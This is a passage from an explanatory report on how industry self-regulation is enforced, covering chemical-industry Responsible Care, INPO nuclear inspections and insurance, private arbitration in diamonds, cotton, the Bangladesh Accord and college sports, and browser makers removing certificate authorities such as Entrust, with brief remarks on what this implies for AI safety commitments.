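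The old codes had also lost much of their purpose, because the law had come to require most of the same things of non-members. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

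If self-reporting had been the main weakness, members should have improved after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results don't rule out a small benefit. Some studies of ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems, found that certified plants cut pollution more than others, but one found no link with lower emissions.

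### The association's reply

Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, said the association was taking Lenox's early findings seriously. He pointed to the new management system and to a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The American Chemistry Council now bases its case for Responsible Care on more recent figures. Its *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses was the lowest on record for the third year running and 26 per cent below the 2017 rate. The council says members are five times safer than US manufacturing and three times safer than the chemical business as a whole. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* also reports a 24 per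 cent fall since 2017 in Tier 1 process safety events, the most serious class of leaks and similar failures.

These figures show that members are relatively safe, but not that the programme made them safe. Large companies with good safety departments may have been safe before they joined, and the comparison with 2017 has no control group. The record on pollution is less clear. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reported that hazardous air pollutants were up 2 per cent since 2017, but pointed out that the number of plants reporting them had risen 14 per cent. The council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reported a 6 per cent fall since 2017. Members supply much of the information, and the council states in *Protecting the Environment* that it cannot independently verify the data.

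### How INPO evaluates a plant

Utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on that accident had urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Three decades later, the federal commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes an INPO evaluation from start to finish. At the time, INPO covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities.

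About a third of an INPO inspection team are permanent inspectors, and another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest are specialists from other utilities who join for that one visit. No peer evaluator may come from the company under inspection. The team spends two weeks reviewing data the plant has sent ahead, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up its findings and going over them with INPO's president.

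On site, the inspectors watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, a start-up or shutdown. They also look at maintenance, engineering, training, workers' exposure to radiation and how the plant learns from its mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to merely tick boxes. The plant must reply with a plan for fixing each problem. INPO follows up on the weakest plants and arranges help from stronger ones. It shares useful lessons with the whole industry on a private website, without naming the plant.

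INPO then grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, between 40 and 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. A 5 means a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual conference, usually in November. INPO's president meets them privately, without their staff, and reads out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot, and those with low grades usually describe what they are doing about it. At dinner, in front of all the guests, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One utility's former chief nuclear officer compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

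If a chief executive does not respond, INPO can go to the company's directors. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the directors to change the company's leadership, and in 1988 its leaders lost their jobs.

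The grades are secret, which makes managers more willing to talk openly to inspectors but prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are accurate. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

### Shared liability and the insurer

Chief executives have a financial reason to care about one another's grades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the industry shares the cost of a serious accident. Each plant site now carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every company must pay up to about $158 million for each large reactor it owns, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. A chemical company may lose some of its reputation when a competitor has an accident, but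 it does not owe the victims anything.

Utilities insure separately against damage to the plant itself through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures. NEIL's staff may visit INPO's office at least once a year to read the grades, but they cannot take copies. Sites with top grades pay lower premiums.

NEIL also requires its policyholders to be active members of INPO. A company that left would have to tell NEIL promptly and show that it had equally good oversight, and none has ever done so. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that, in practice, NEIL's board would soon discuss withdrawing the company's cover. Federal rules require the owner of a power reactor to carry about $1.06 billion of property insurance, so losing cover could put the plant's licence in doubt. This makes *s*, the share of a membership's benefits still available outside,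 very small. It is harder to judge how much the premium discount adds, because outsiders can't see the grades or what each site pays.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public regulator, backs up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body, and can act when INPO's own enforcement fails. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a history of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox record two cases in which INPO gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

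### Has INPO made nuclear power safer?

No US nuclear plant has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. Unplanned automatic shutdowns (scrams) fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. US reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The figure has mostly been around 90 per cent or higher since.

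INPO was one of many changes after 1979. The NRC ordered new equipment, better control rooms and more operator training, and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. From the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so plant owners there could no longer count on passing the cost of an idle reactor on to customers. Experienced companies bought reactors from smaller utilities. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that competition and consolidation together raised reactors' operating performance by about 10 per cent. About a dozen reactors also closed between 1989 and 1998, and closing a weak plant raises the industry average even if no other plant improves.

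Most of the fall in scrams came in the 1980s, before competition and consolidation, so credit for it belongs mainly to INPO, the NRC and the utilities' own alarm at Three Mile Island. Most of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when markets were changing too. INPO's share of the credit for the 1980s is very hard to separate from the NRC's, because both were pressing the same plants at the same time. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That result is an estimate, because nobody can observe how the same reactors would have run without INPO.

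INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had grown for years while inspectors from INPO and the NRC visited the plant.

Membership may also pay for itself, which would make enforcement easier. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. If INPO prevents one scram per reactor every ten years, it roughly covers its cost.

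### The start-ups that have not joined

Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but many of the companies now developing new reactors do not. Nine companies are taking part in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of them, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, possibly within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible but did not commit to it, and the other four gave no answer.

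Aalo was the most specific about its reasons. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that it was "too early" to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had settled how it would oversee commercial microreactors, and that applying INPO's methods to smaller reactors raised questions. In the meantime, the company would draw on INPO's best practices. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, gave a different explanation, saying that newcomers question anything that does not directly earn money and have not yet seen the savings that INPO's older members have.

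Place answered that an accident at any plant, including a newcomer's, would hurt the whole industry. He acknowledged that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors. He said it was inviting newcomers onto a committee that would help shape how it works with them. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with five others.

One developer, TerraPower, has since become a full member. INPO accepted it on 21 July 2026 as its first advanced reactor company, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming and joined as an operating member, the status for companies that will run their own plants. In TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026), chief executive Chris Levesque described INPO's members as "a community that promotes the highest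 levels of safety".

By then, four start-ups had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, meeting President Trump's target date of 4 July. They included Aalo, Antares Nuclear and Deployable Energy, according to Nuclear News' *Reactor criticality, states’ new nuclear plans among NECX 2026 highlights* (2026). TerraPower was the first advanced reactor company to join INPO, so none of the four was a member when its reactor started.

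The outside pressures that keep utilities in INPO are weaker for small developers. The Price-Anderson Act requires shared payments only for reactors of at least 100 megawatts electric, which will include TerraPower's plant but not a microreactor. Insurers may still put pressure on the newcomers later, because they use INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

The NRC is planning fewer inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified the cuts by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That reasoning holds only for companies that belong to INPO.

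### Which differences explain the results?

Nuclear power has the better safety record since its reforms, but the two schemes differ in many ways at once.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care since 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself, with an optional outside review | Independent auditors, every three years | INPO staff and peers from other utilities, every two years |
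| What they check | Whether procedures are in place | Whether the management system works as required | How people actually run the plant |
| Who can act on a bad result | The association, which never expelled anyone | The auditor, by refusing a certificate, and the association | Other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC |

The clearest test of outside inspection is Responsible Care, which added it in 2005 while much else about the chemical industry stayed the same. Neither emissions nor accidents changed detectably as a result. This is evidence that outside auditors alone are not enough. INPO's inspections could still be useful, because its teams spend two weeks watching people run the plant, whereas chemical auditors review a company's management system.

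The evidence for private ranking is weaker. Both industries used it, but the chemical association began only in 2000, near the end of the period that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied, and nobody has isolated its effect. The oil spill commission repeated a claim that peer pressure explained Responsible Care's success more than formal sanctions did, but King and Lenox's results make that doubtful for the early years. Ranking may work better among 26 chief executives whose companies seldom competed for the same customers than among 191 chemical firms that often did.

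Congress introduced the shared liability payments in 1975, originally at no more than $5 million per reactor, and the NRC began work the same year, so both were in place when Three Mile Island melted down. They were not enough without inspection by the industry itself, just as certification was not enough for chemical companies without a strong regulator or insurer ready to act on it. This suggests that inspection and outside backing work best together, but the inference rests on two industries, and the NRC also became much stricter after the accident.

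A firmer answer would require comparing INPO's members with nuclear plants it does not cover. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm adopts such a programme at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Start-ups that stay out of INPO would provide the first such comparison, but their reactors will be smaller, newer and often of a different design, so it will be hard to tell how much of any difference in safety is due to INPO.

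## Contracts and private arbitration

INPO has an insurer and a regulator to act on its grades. An association with neither can still rely on the courts. Before any dispute arises, its members sign a contract promising to accept the decision of named arbitrators, and a court will enforce that decision against a member that refuses. A member that resigns can escape an association's fine but still owes an arbitration award.

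### How a private ruling becomes enforceable

Arbitration is a private hearing that ends in a decision, called an award, which both sides agreed in advance to accept. If the loser does not pay, the winner can ask a court to confirm the award. Confirmation gives it the force of a court judgment, so officials can seize the loser's money or goods. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 and similar state laws, judges can set an award aside for bias or unfair procedure, but very rarely for errors of fact or law. The New York Convention of 1958 commits more than 170 countries to enforcing foreign awards on similar terms.

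Mediation, also called conciliation, is weaker than arbitration. A mediator helps the two sides look for a settlement, and either can walk away. A pledge is weaker still. A company that announces on its website that it will test its products has usually made no contract, because it made the promise to nobody in particular and got nothing in return. Without a contract, nobody can take the company to an arbitrator for breaking its promise.

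### The New York Diamond Dealers Club

The best-known study of such a system is *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, which drew on interviews with diamond traders and on the bylaws of the New York Diamond Dealers Club, the largest diamond exchange, or bourse, in the United States. The club had about 2,000 members, who handled about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the country. Dealers closed sales with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche* (luck and blessing). Buyers often paid 30 or 60 days later, so the seller was in effect lending them the price of the stone.

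An applicant to the diamond club needed two years in the trade. The club posted the applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object, charged $5,000, and kept newcomers on probation for two years. It also made newcomers sign an agreement to take any diamond dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators. A member who went to court instead of arbitration risked a fine or expulsion, and the court would decline to hear the case.

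Each dispute went first to compulsory conciliation. If that failed, arbitrators elected by the members heard the case and ruled within ten days. They followed trade custom instead of New York contract law, gave no reasons, and could award damages greater than the loss. In one case a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered him to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. Only 30 to 40 of about 150 complaints a year reached a judgment, partly because dealers who could not predict the ruling preferred to settle.

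The club kept a case secret as long as the loser paid. If the loser did not pay within ten working days, it hung the loser's photograph and the decision in the clubroom and told the other exchanges in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses. The federation had twenty exchanges, and each had to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed. Most dealers traded abroad often, so a dealer who defaulted in New York could lose business in Antwerp or Tel Aviv.

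Suppose arbitrators order a dealer to pay $100,000, and trading at the bourses earns him $20,000 a year. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, his future trade is worth $200,000, so he pays to keep it. If he could keep 60 per cent of that trade with people who ignore the notice, he would lose only $80,000 by refusing and would rather not pay. But once a court confirms the award, he owes the $100,000 anyway, plus 15 per cent under the club's bylaws for the winner's legal costs, and the whole trade hears about the case.

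Winners rarely had to go that far. Bernstein concludes that dealers stayed honest because they feared for their reputations, and that arbitration worked mainly by putting those reputations at stake. Dealers told her they traded on the same terms with non-members, who had not signed the clause. This is only their own account, though, and some dealers had left a new club in Los Angeles partly because it offered no arbitration.

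### What made it work

Dealers expected to meet again, and Bernstein uses a model from the economist Robert Sugden to show why this matters. In the model, keeping a promise costs a dealer *c*, he gains *b* when the other side keeps its promise, and the chance of another deal between them is *k*. If he cheats, he saves *c* now but loses *b* at the next deal, when the other side retaliates. He does better by keeping his promise when *kb* > *c*. If keeping a promise costs $60 and the other side's promise is worth $100, the chance of another deal has to be above 60 per cent.

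Most dealers also belonged to the same community, as Orthodox Jews had long dominated the trade, and the club had a synagogue on its premises. The club's arbitrators sometimes turned to rabbinical courts, which could ban a person from Jewish communal life. News also travelled quickly through brokers and trading-floor gossip.

The club had much less power over a member who paid his debts. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press. Bernstein says the real reason was that members disliked the price list he published. He sued, and the dispute led the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, to investigate. The club settled and took him back, and he later became one of its arbitrators. Other dealers had no reason to shun him, because they could learn nothing from his expulsion about whether he could be trusted to pay.

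### The cotton trade

Cotton merchants have run a similar system since the mid-1800s. Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, found that merchants write most domestic contracts under privately drafted rules and send disputes to merchant tribunals. Those who lose generally pay promptly. Unlike the diamond arbitrators, these tribunals publish written opinions, so traders can learn what the rules mean from past cases.

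Punishment between traders tends to be mild. Some told Bernstein that they would refuse to deal with an offender for a set period, or spread a little gossip, and then go back to normal, much like the graduated sanctions in the villages Ostrom studied. Such forgiveness is riskier under public law, because a US court may treat past leniency as evidence of what a contract means. A merchant who overlooks one late delivery may then find it harder to complain about the next.

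### What has weakened both systems

The Rapaport case made the diamond club cautious. By the time Bernstein wrote, it would not expel a member for ignoring an award until a court had confirmed the award, and lawyers routinely attended hearings. The bigger changes came later. Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among merchants has eroded and they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Richman's earlier *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* listed several pressures on the trade: low-wage workers in India had displaced better-paid Western merchants, consumers wanted more scrutiny of secretive networks, and De Beers, which long controlled most of the world's rough diamonds, had begun selling directly to the public. Where these pressures reduce a dealer's future business at the bourse, the dealer has less to lose by cheating.

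The cotton trade also spread beyond its old circle of traders. Cotton Grower's *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade* attributes this to the rapid growth of textile production in developing countries, where respect for contracts and arbitration awards had not kept up. In 2011 the price of cotton passed $2 a pound and then fell by more than half, and many firms broke contracts that had become expensive to honor. The International Cotton Association in Liverpool lists firms that have not paid awards and tells its members not to trade with them, a kind of boycott that antitrust law can restrict. A listed mill may still find a seller outside the association or buy through a related company.

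The awards are as enforceable as before, but a winner who has to pursue a foreign mill through its local courts loses the speed that made arbitration attractive. Some local courts are also slow or unreliable.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Diamond and cotton traders mostly enforce debts to one another, but the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh used the same legal device to protect factory workers. In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had signed an earlier safety agreement in 2012, but it needed four signatories to take effect. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens of brands signed the Accord with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and their Bangladeshi affiliates. More than 200 brands eventually joined, buying from about 1,600 factories.

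For five years, each brand had to make its suppliers accept independent inspections and finish repairs by set deadlines, and stop buying from factories that refused. It also had to agree prices or other terms that let factories afford the repairs, and pay up to $500,000 a year towards the programme, depending on how much it bought.

Any signatory could bring a charge against another. The charge went first to a steering committee of three union and three company representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Either side could then take the matter to binding arbitration, and the winner could enforce the award in the courts of the loser's home country. Workers could report dangers to the Accord's staff but could not start an arbitration. Factory owners had not signed, so the unions had no claim against them under the Accord. The main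 way to press owners to make repairs was through the brands' orders.

In 2016, IndustriALL and UNI brought two cases against global brands whose names remain confidential. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both. The unions said the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time or made the repairs financially feasible. The brands objected that the steering committee had not first decided the charges, but the arbitrators rejected that objection in September 2017. One brand settled that December on undisclosed terms. The other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 was for a union fund that supports supply-chain workers.

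The $2 million comes to about $13,000 per factory, while serious structural or fire-safety work could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Because both cases settled, no tribunal ruled on how much a brand must pay to make repairs "feasible". Still, the cases showed that unions could make a multinational company pay over a promise about factories it did not own, which a public pledge would not have allowed.

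When the first Accord ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards that inspectors found on their first visits, and the figure passed 90 per cent by 2020. After pressure from factory owners and Bangladesh's courts, the Accord handed its inspections there to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in June 2020. Factory owners sit on its board with brands and unions, and some labour groups worry that this weakens its independence. The brands' duties are now in a separate contract, the International Accord, which began in 2021 and has since expanded to Pakistan. It still provides for arbitration. The current version took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for another three, so it should bind the brands until late 2029.

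### The rival Alliance

Several large North American retailers refused to sign the Accord. Gap objected to the arbitration clause and said it would sign if the clause changed, and Walmart announced its own inspections. In July 2013 they and other companies founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which ran until the end of 2018 and covered several hundred factories.

Alliance members also signed a contract, which bound each of them to pay fees of up to $1 million a year. But no union was a party to it. If a member ignored its safety duties, only the other companies and the Alliance's board could act, and the main penalty was expulsion.

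The Alliance reported 93 per cent of repairs complete when it closed, somewhat more than the Accord had reported that year. The Accord's stronger contract therefore did not produce visibly faster repairs, though the figures are hard to compare because each programme measured its own progress. Many factories supplied members of both, and both programmes cut off suppliers that fell behind, so factory owners faced much the same threat under either. The contracts differed in how they could be enforced against a brand that broke its commitments, and workers and unions had no way to enforce the Alliance's.

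### The College Sports Commission's agreement

In US college sport, universities were asked to give up their right to resist a private body's penalties, and many have not done so. In June 2025 a federal judge approved the settlement of *House v. NCAA*, which lets universities pay athletes directly up to a yearly cap. The new College Sports Commission enforces the cap and reviews athletes' sponsorship deals, known as name, image and likeness (NIL) deals, to stop donors from disguising extra wages as advertising.

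On 19 November 2025 the College Sports Commission sent universities an 11-page agreement, with a deadline of 3 December. A university that signed would give up its right to sue the commission and give it wide latitude to impose penalties, according to the Associated Press' *Schools receive landmark ‘University Participation Agreement’ from college sports enforcement arm* (2025). Front Office Sports' *Conferences Agree to Terms of House v. NCAA Enforcement Memo* reports that universities would also be responsible for their athletes and the donor groups that pay those athletes, and could be punished for a lawsuit by a related party, including the state's attorney general. Possible penalties include lost conference revenue and a limited ban from postseason games, according to On3's *College Sports Commission, power conferences finalize participation agreement*.

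Texas Tech resisted first. Front Office Sports' *Schools Consider Not Signing House v. NCAA Enforcement Memo* reports that the university's general counsel advised it not to sign. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, also intervened, and the deadline passed without all the signatures. The Tennessee Attorney General (2025), joined by the attorneys general of seven other states, warned that the agreement would harm athletes, end transparency and punish universities if anyone held the commission to account for breaking the law. Their letter called the agreement "cartoonishly villainous". The objection about lawsuits is strong, because a public university cannot stop an elected attorney general from suing.

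The presidents of Arizona, Washington, Virginia Tech and Georgia urged others to sign, according to Steptoe's *Another Open Question in NIL Enforcement* (2026). The University of Arizona's *A necessary step forward for college athletics* argued that new rules "without clear enforcement mechanisms lack credibility".

The agreement takes effect only if all 68 universities in the four richest conferences sign. This protects each one from accepting penalties that its rivals escape, but it also gives each one a veto. If every university were 95 per cent likely to sign, and each decided independently, the chance that all 68 would sign is 0.95⁶⁸, or about 3 per cent. At 99 per cent each, the chance is still only about 50 per cent. In practice the universities watch one another, which can lead them to sign quickly or, as here, to delay. In the Associated Press' *'Time to stick out your neck,' college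 CEO tells schools*, Bryan Seeley, who runs the commission, thought that most wanted to sign but asked themselves "Why am I going to stick my neck out?"

In May 2026 the Big 12, which includes Texas Tech, became the first Power Four conference whose members all agreed. Its board of presidents and chancellors voted unanimously to sign, which the other three conferences had not done, according to the Associated Press' *Big 12 becoming first Power Four conference to have all members agree*.

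319 universities accepted the settlement's rules by choosing to pay athletes (Pells, 2026, *Sobering details on first year of NIL payouts by athletic programs*). Without the signed agreements, the commission turned to investigations and letters of inquiry, which the law firm BakerHostetler's *Uniformity or Uncertainty* describes as an attempt to exert influence despite the resistance. By October, between five and ten universities were under investigation over alleged attempts to get round the cap (Talty, 2026, *Multiple Power Four programs face College Sports Commission investigations*).

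The conferences are also building their own controls. In October the Southeastern Conference (SEC) followed the Big Ten in adopting a uniform contract for athletes (Marcello 2026, *SEC adopts standardized NIL contracts in latest step toward self-governance*). Conferences can still threaten to expel a member, a power the commission lacks. On 3 December 2026 the SEC and Louisiana State University settled a dispute over former professional players that had put the university's membership at risk (Scarborough 2026, *SEC, LSU reach resolution, ending threat of expelling school*).

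Congress could make signatures matter less with a bill that the Senate passed in the autumn. The bill would write the pay cap into law and protect national rules on athletes' pay from antitrust suits, according to the Knight Commission's *Protect College Sports Act of 2026* (2026). After the November elections, Law360's *Dem Takeover Points To Reset On College Sports Legislation* called quick action unlikely because the incoming Democratic majority wants to change the bill.

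### What a binding clause needs

These cases suggest that a clause binds in practice only if somebody has the legal right to bring a claim, known as standing, and a reason to use it. An unpaid diamond seller has both, as did the unions in Bangladesh, whose members worked in the factories. The Alliance's companies had little reason to bring claims against one another, since each might be the next to fall short. Most AI safety commitments are promises to the public at large, which give nobody standing.

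The duty must also be one that an arbitrator can measure. It is easy to judge whether someone paid $40,000 within 30 days or installed a fire door by a deadline. Judging whether terms are "financially feasible" is much harder, and the chemical industry's promise of "ongoing reduction" in waste would give an arbitrator almost no standard to apply.

Finally, the contract should state what happens after a breach. The diamond club let its arbitrators award whatever they thought right, which worked because both sides trusted them, at least for a time. The Accord set no sum for a missed repair, so the unions would have had to prove the loss caused by a late sprinkler system. A fixed sum avoids the need for that proof, but US courts may strike it out as a penalty if it is far above any reasonable estimate of the loss, as Bernstein notes. The cost of the unfinished repair would be a safer sum, since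 it can be estimated in advance and could pay for the work.

| | Who can bring a claim, and why they would | Duty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond club | A member who has lost money | Pay or deliver as agreed | Any sum the arbitrators choose, then public posting |
| Bangladesh Accord | Unions, whose members are at risk | Repairs by a deadline; "feasible" terms | An arbitrator's award, with no fixed sum |
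| Alliance | Fellow companies, with little reason to act | Fees, inspections and repairs | Mainly expulsion |
| College Sports Commission (proposed) | The commission, whose job is enforcement | A pay cap; sponsorship deals at a fair price | Loss of revenue or postseason games |

Parties are less willing to sign a clause that meets all of these conditions. Gap and Walmart stayed out of the Accord, and Texas Tech balked at giving up its right to sue. The Accord bound each brand as soon as it signed, so one company's refusal did not release the others. The College Sports Commission made its agreement depend on every university signing, and a few reluctant ones held up the rest.

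## Outside parties who act on an association's rules

Gatekeepers are outside parties that can refuse rule-breakers something they need. The brands in the Bangladesh Accord acted as gatekeepers because they could refuse orders to factories that broke the rules. The insurer that requires utilities to belong to INPO is another, as is a government that pays student aid only to accredited colleges. AI developers similarly depend on chip makers, cloud companies and insurers.

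Outside parties that control access to customers, insurance or publication can often enforce a rule that the association itself cannot. A member that resigns to escape a penalty still needs these things, and an outsider that receives no dues has less reason to go easy on a large member.

### Browsers and website certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It does this with a certificate, a digital file that ties the site's name to the key the browser uses to encrypt what it sends. Companies called certification authorities issue certificates. Chrome keeps a list of the authorities it recognises, as Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains, and users may see a warning when a certificate comes from an authority not on the list. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Apple keep their own lists.

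Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Bylaws* call it a voluntary gathering with "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the authorities and a majority of those cast by the browser makers, so neither side can impose one on the other. The forum has no fines, and losing a seat in it would not stop an authority from selling certificates. The browser makers enforce the rules, since each requires the authorities on its list to follow them and can drop one that does not.

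### How Entrust lost its place

Entrust, an American security company, sold certificates to banks, airlines and governments. On 4 March 2024 Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome's list but was writing in a personal capacity, told Entrust that some of its certificates lacked a required web link to the company's published practices. The missing link put nobody in obvious danger. The forum had recently begun to discourage the link in its general rules but still required it for this class of certificate.

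The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the faulty certificates, but it declined to do so and kept issuing them. Its representative, paul.vanbrouwershaven (2024), put the number of faulty certificates at 24,819 in *Entrust*, on Mozilla's public bug tracker. He argued that replacing them would burden thousands of customers and make nobody safer, and Entrust proposed changing the rule instead. One critic pointed out that he was also the forum's vice-chair.

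Other contributors replied that Entrust could simply put the link back, and that another authority had revoked 2.7 million certificates in five days. One asked what Entrust would do if thieves had stolen the keys to all 24,000 certificates. The missing link was harmless, but it mattered because an authority that cannot replace certificates quickly over such a fault cannot do so in an emergency either.

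Entrust eventually began revoking the faulty certificates, but slowly. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) put their final number at about 26,668, of which the company had revoked 55 per cent by 1 May. Mozilla's list of breaches also included late reports, other faulty certificates and earlier broken promises to revoke on time. Wilson (2024), who manages Mozilla's list of authorities, gave Entrust until 7 June to offer a credible plan for regaining trust.

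Google decided on 27 June, less than four months after Dickson's message, that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after a cut-off date, which it later set at 11 November. Visitors to a site using a rejected certificate would see a full-page warning. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, called the decision firm but left open the possibility of Entrust regaining trust.

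Mozilla followed on 31 July with a cut-off of 30 November. Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and then broken. Entrust first arranged to vet customers for another authority, SSL.com. In January 2025 it announced that it had sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo (Entrust, 2025), and it completed the transfer that September.

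The browsers set a cut-off date and kept accepting certificates issued before it until they expired, so that websites would not break overnight and their owners would have time to switch. SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended* describes this as a way to retire a certificate authority that falls short but is not an immediate danger. It criticizes how the browsers applied the method.

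### Removals in 2025 and 2026

Google dropped two more authorities in 2025, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gave much the same reasons as for Entrust and set a cut-off of 31 July 2025.

In 2026 Chrome also enforced a rule of its own, which from 15 June required authorities to keep website certificates in a separate hierarchy from other kinds. Chrome found that the Spanish company Firmaprofesional had not done so and set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional (2026) decided to withdraw from the browsers' lists rather than seek an exemption. Authorities can vote on the forum's rules but not on Chrome's, so a strong gatekeeper can write rules as well as enforce them.

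The most urgent case concerned eMudhra, an Indian company. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eight of its secret keys had been generated with almost no randomness. Anyone could work them out and forge certificates. Mozilla received a report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the affected certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) dates Apple's block to 19 October.

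On 22 October eMudhra announced that it was leaving the global website-certificate business. IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026) reports the company's defence that it had revoked the affected authorities within 14 hours and that none of them had issued a certificate to a website. The business brought in only about 1 per cent of eMudhra's revenue, but the company's shares fell 20 per cent that day, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* (2026). Investors may have feared that customers for its other security products would lose confidence too.

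After eMudhra left, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced a cut-off of 16 November for the company's remaining entry, because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys.

### Medical journals and unregistered trials

A company that runs ten trials of a drug and publishes the three that went well can make a useless drug look effective. Registering every trial in a public database before it starts makes the unpublished ones harder to hide, because anyone can see that they exist and what they were designed to measure. The cancer researcher John Simes proposed an international registry in 1986. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, after a law required sponsors to register trials for serious diseases, but many sponsors ignored the requirement.

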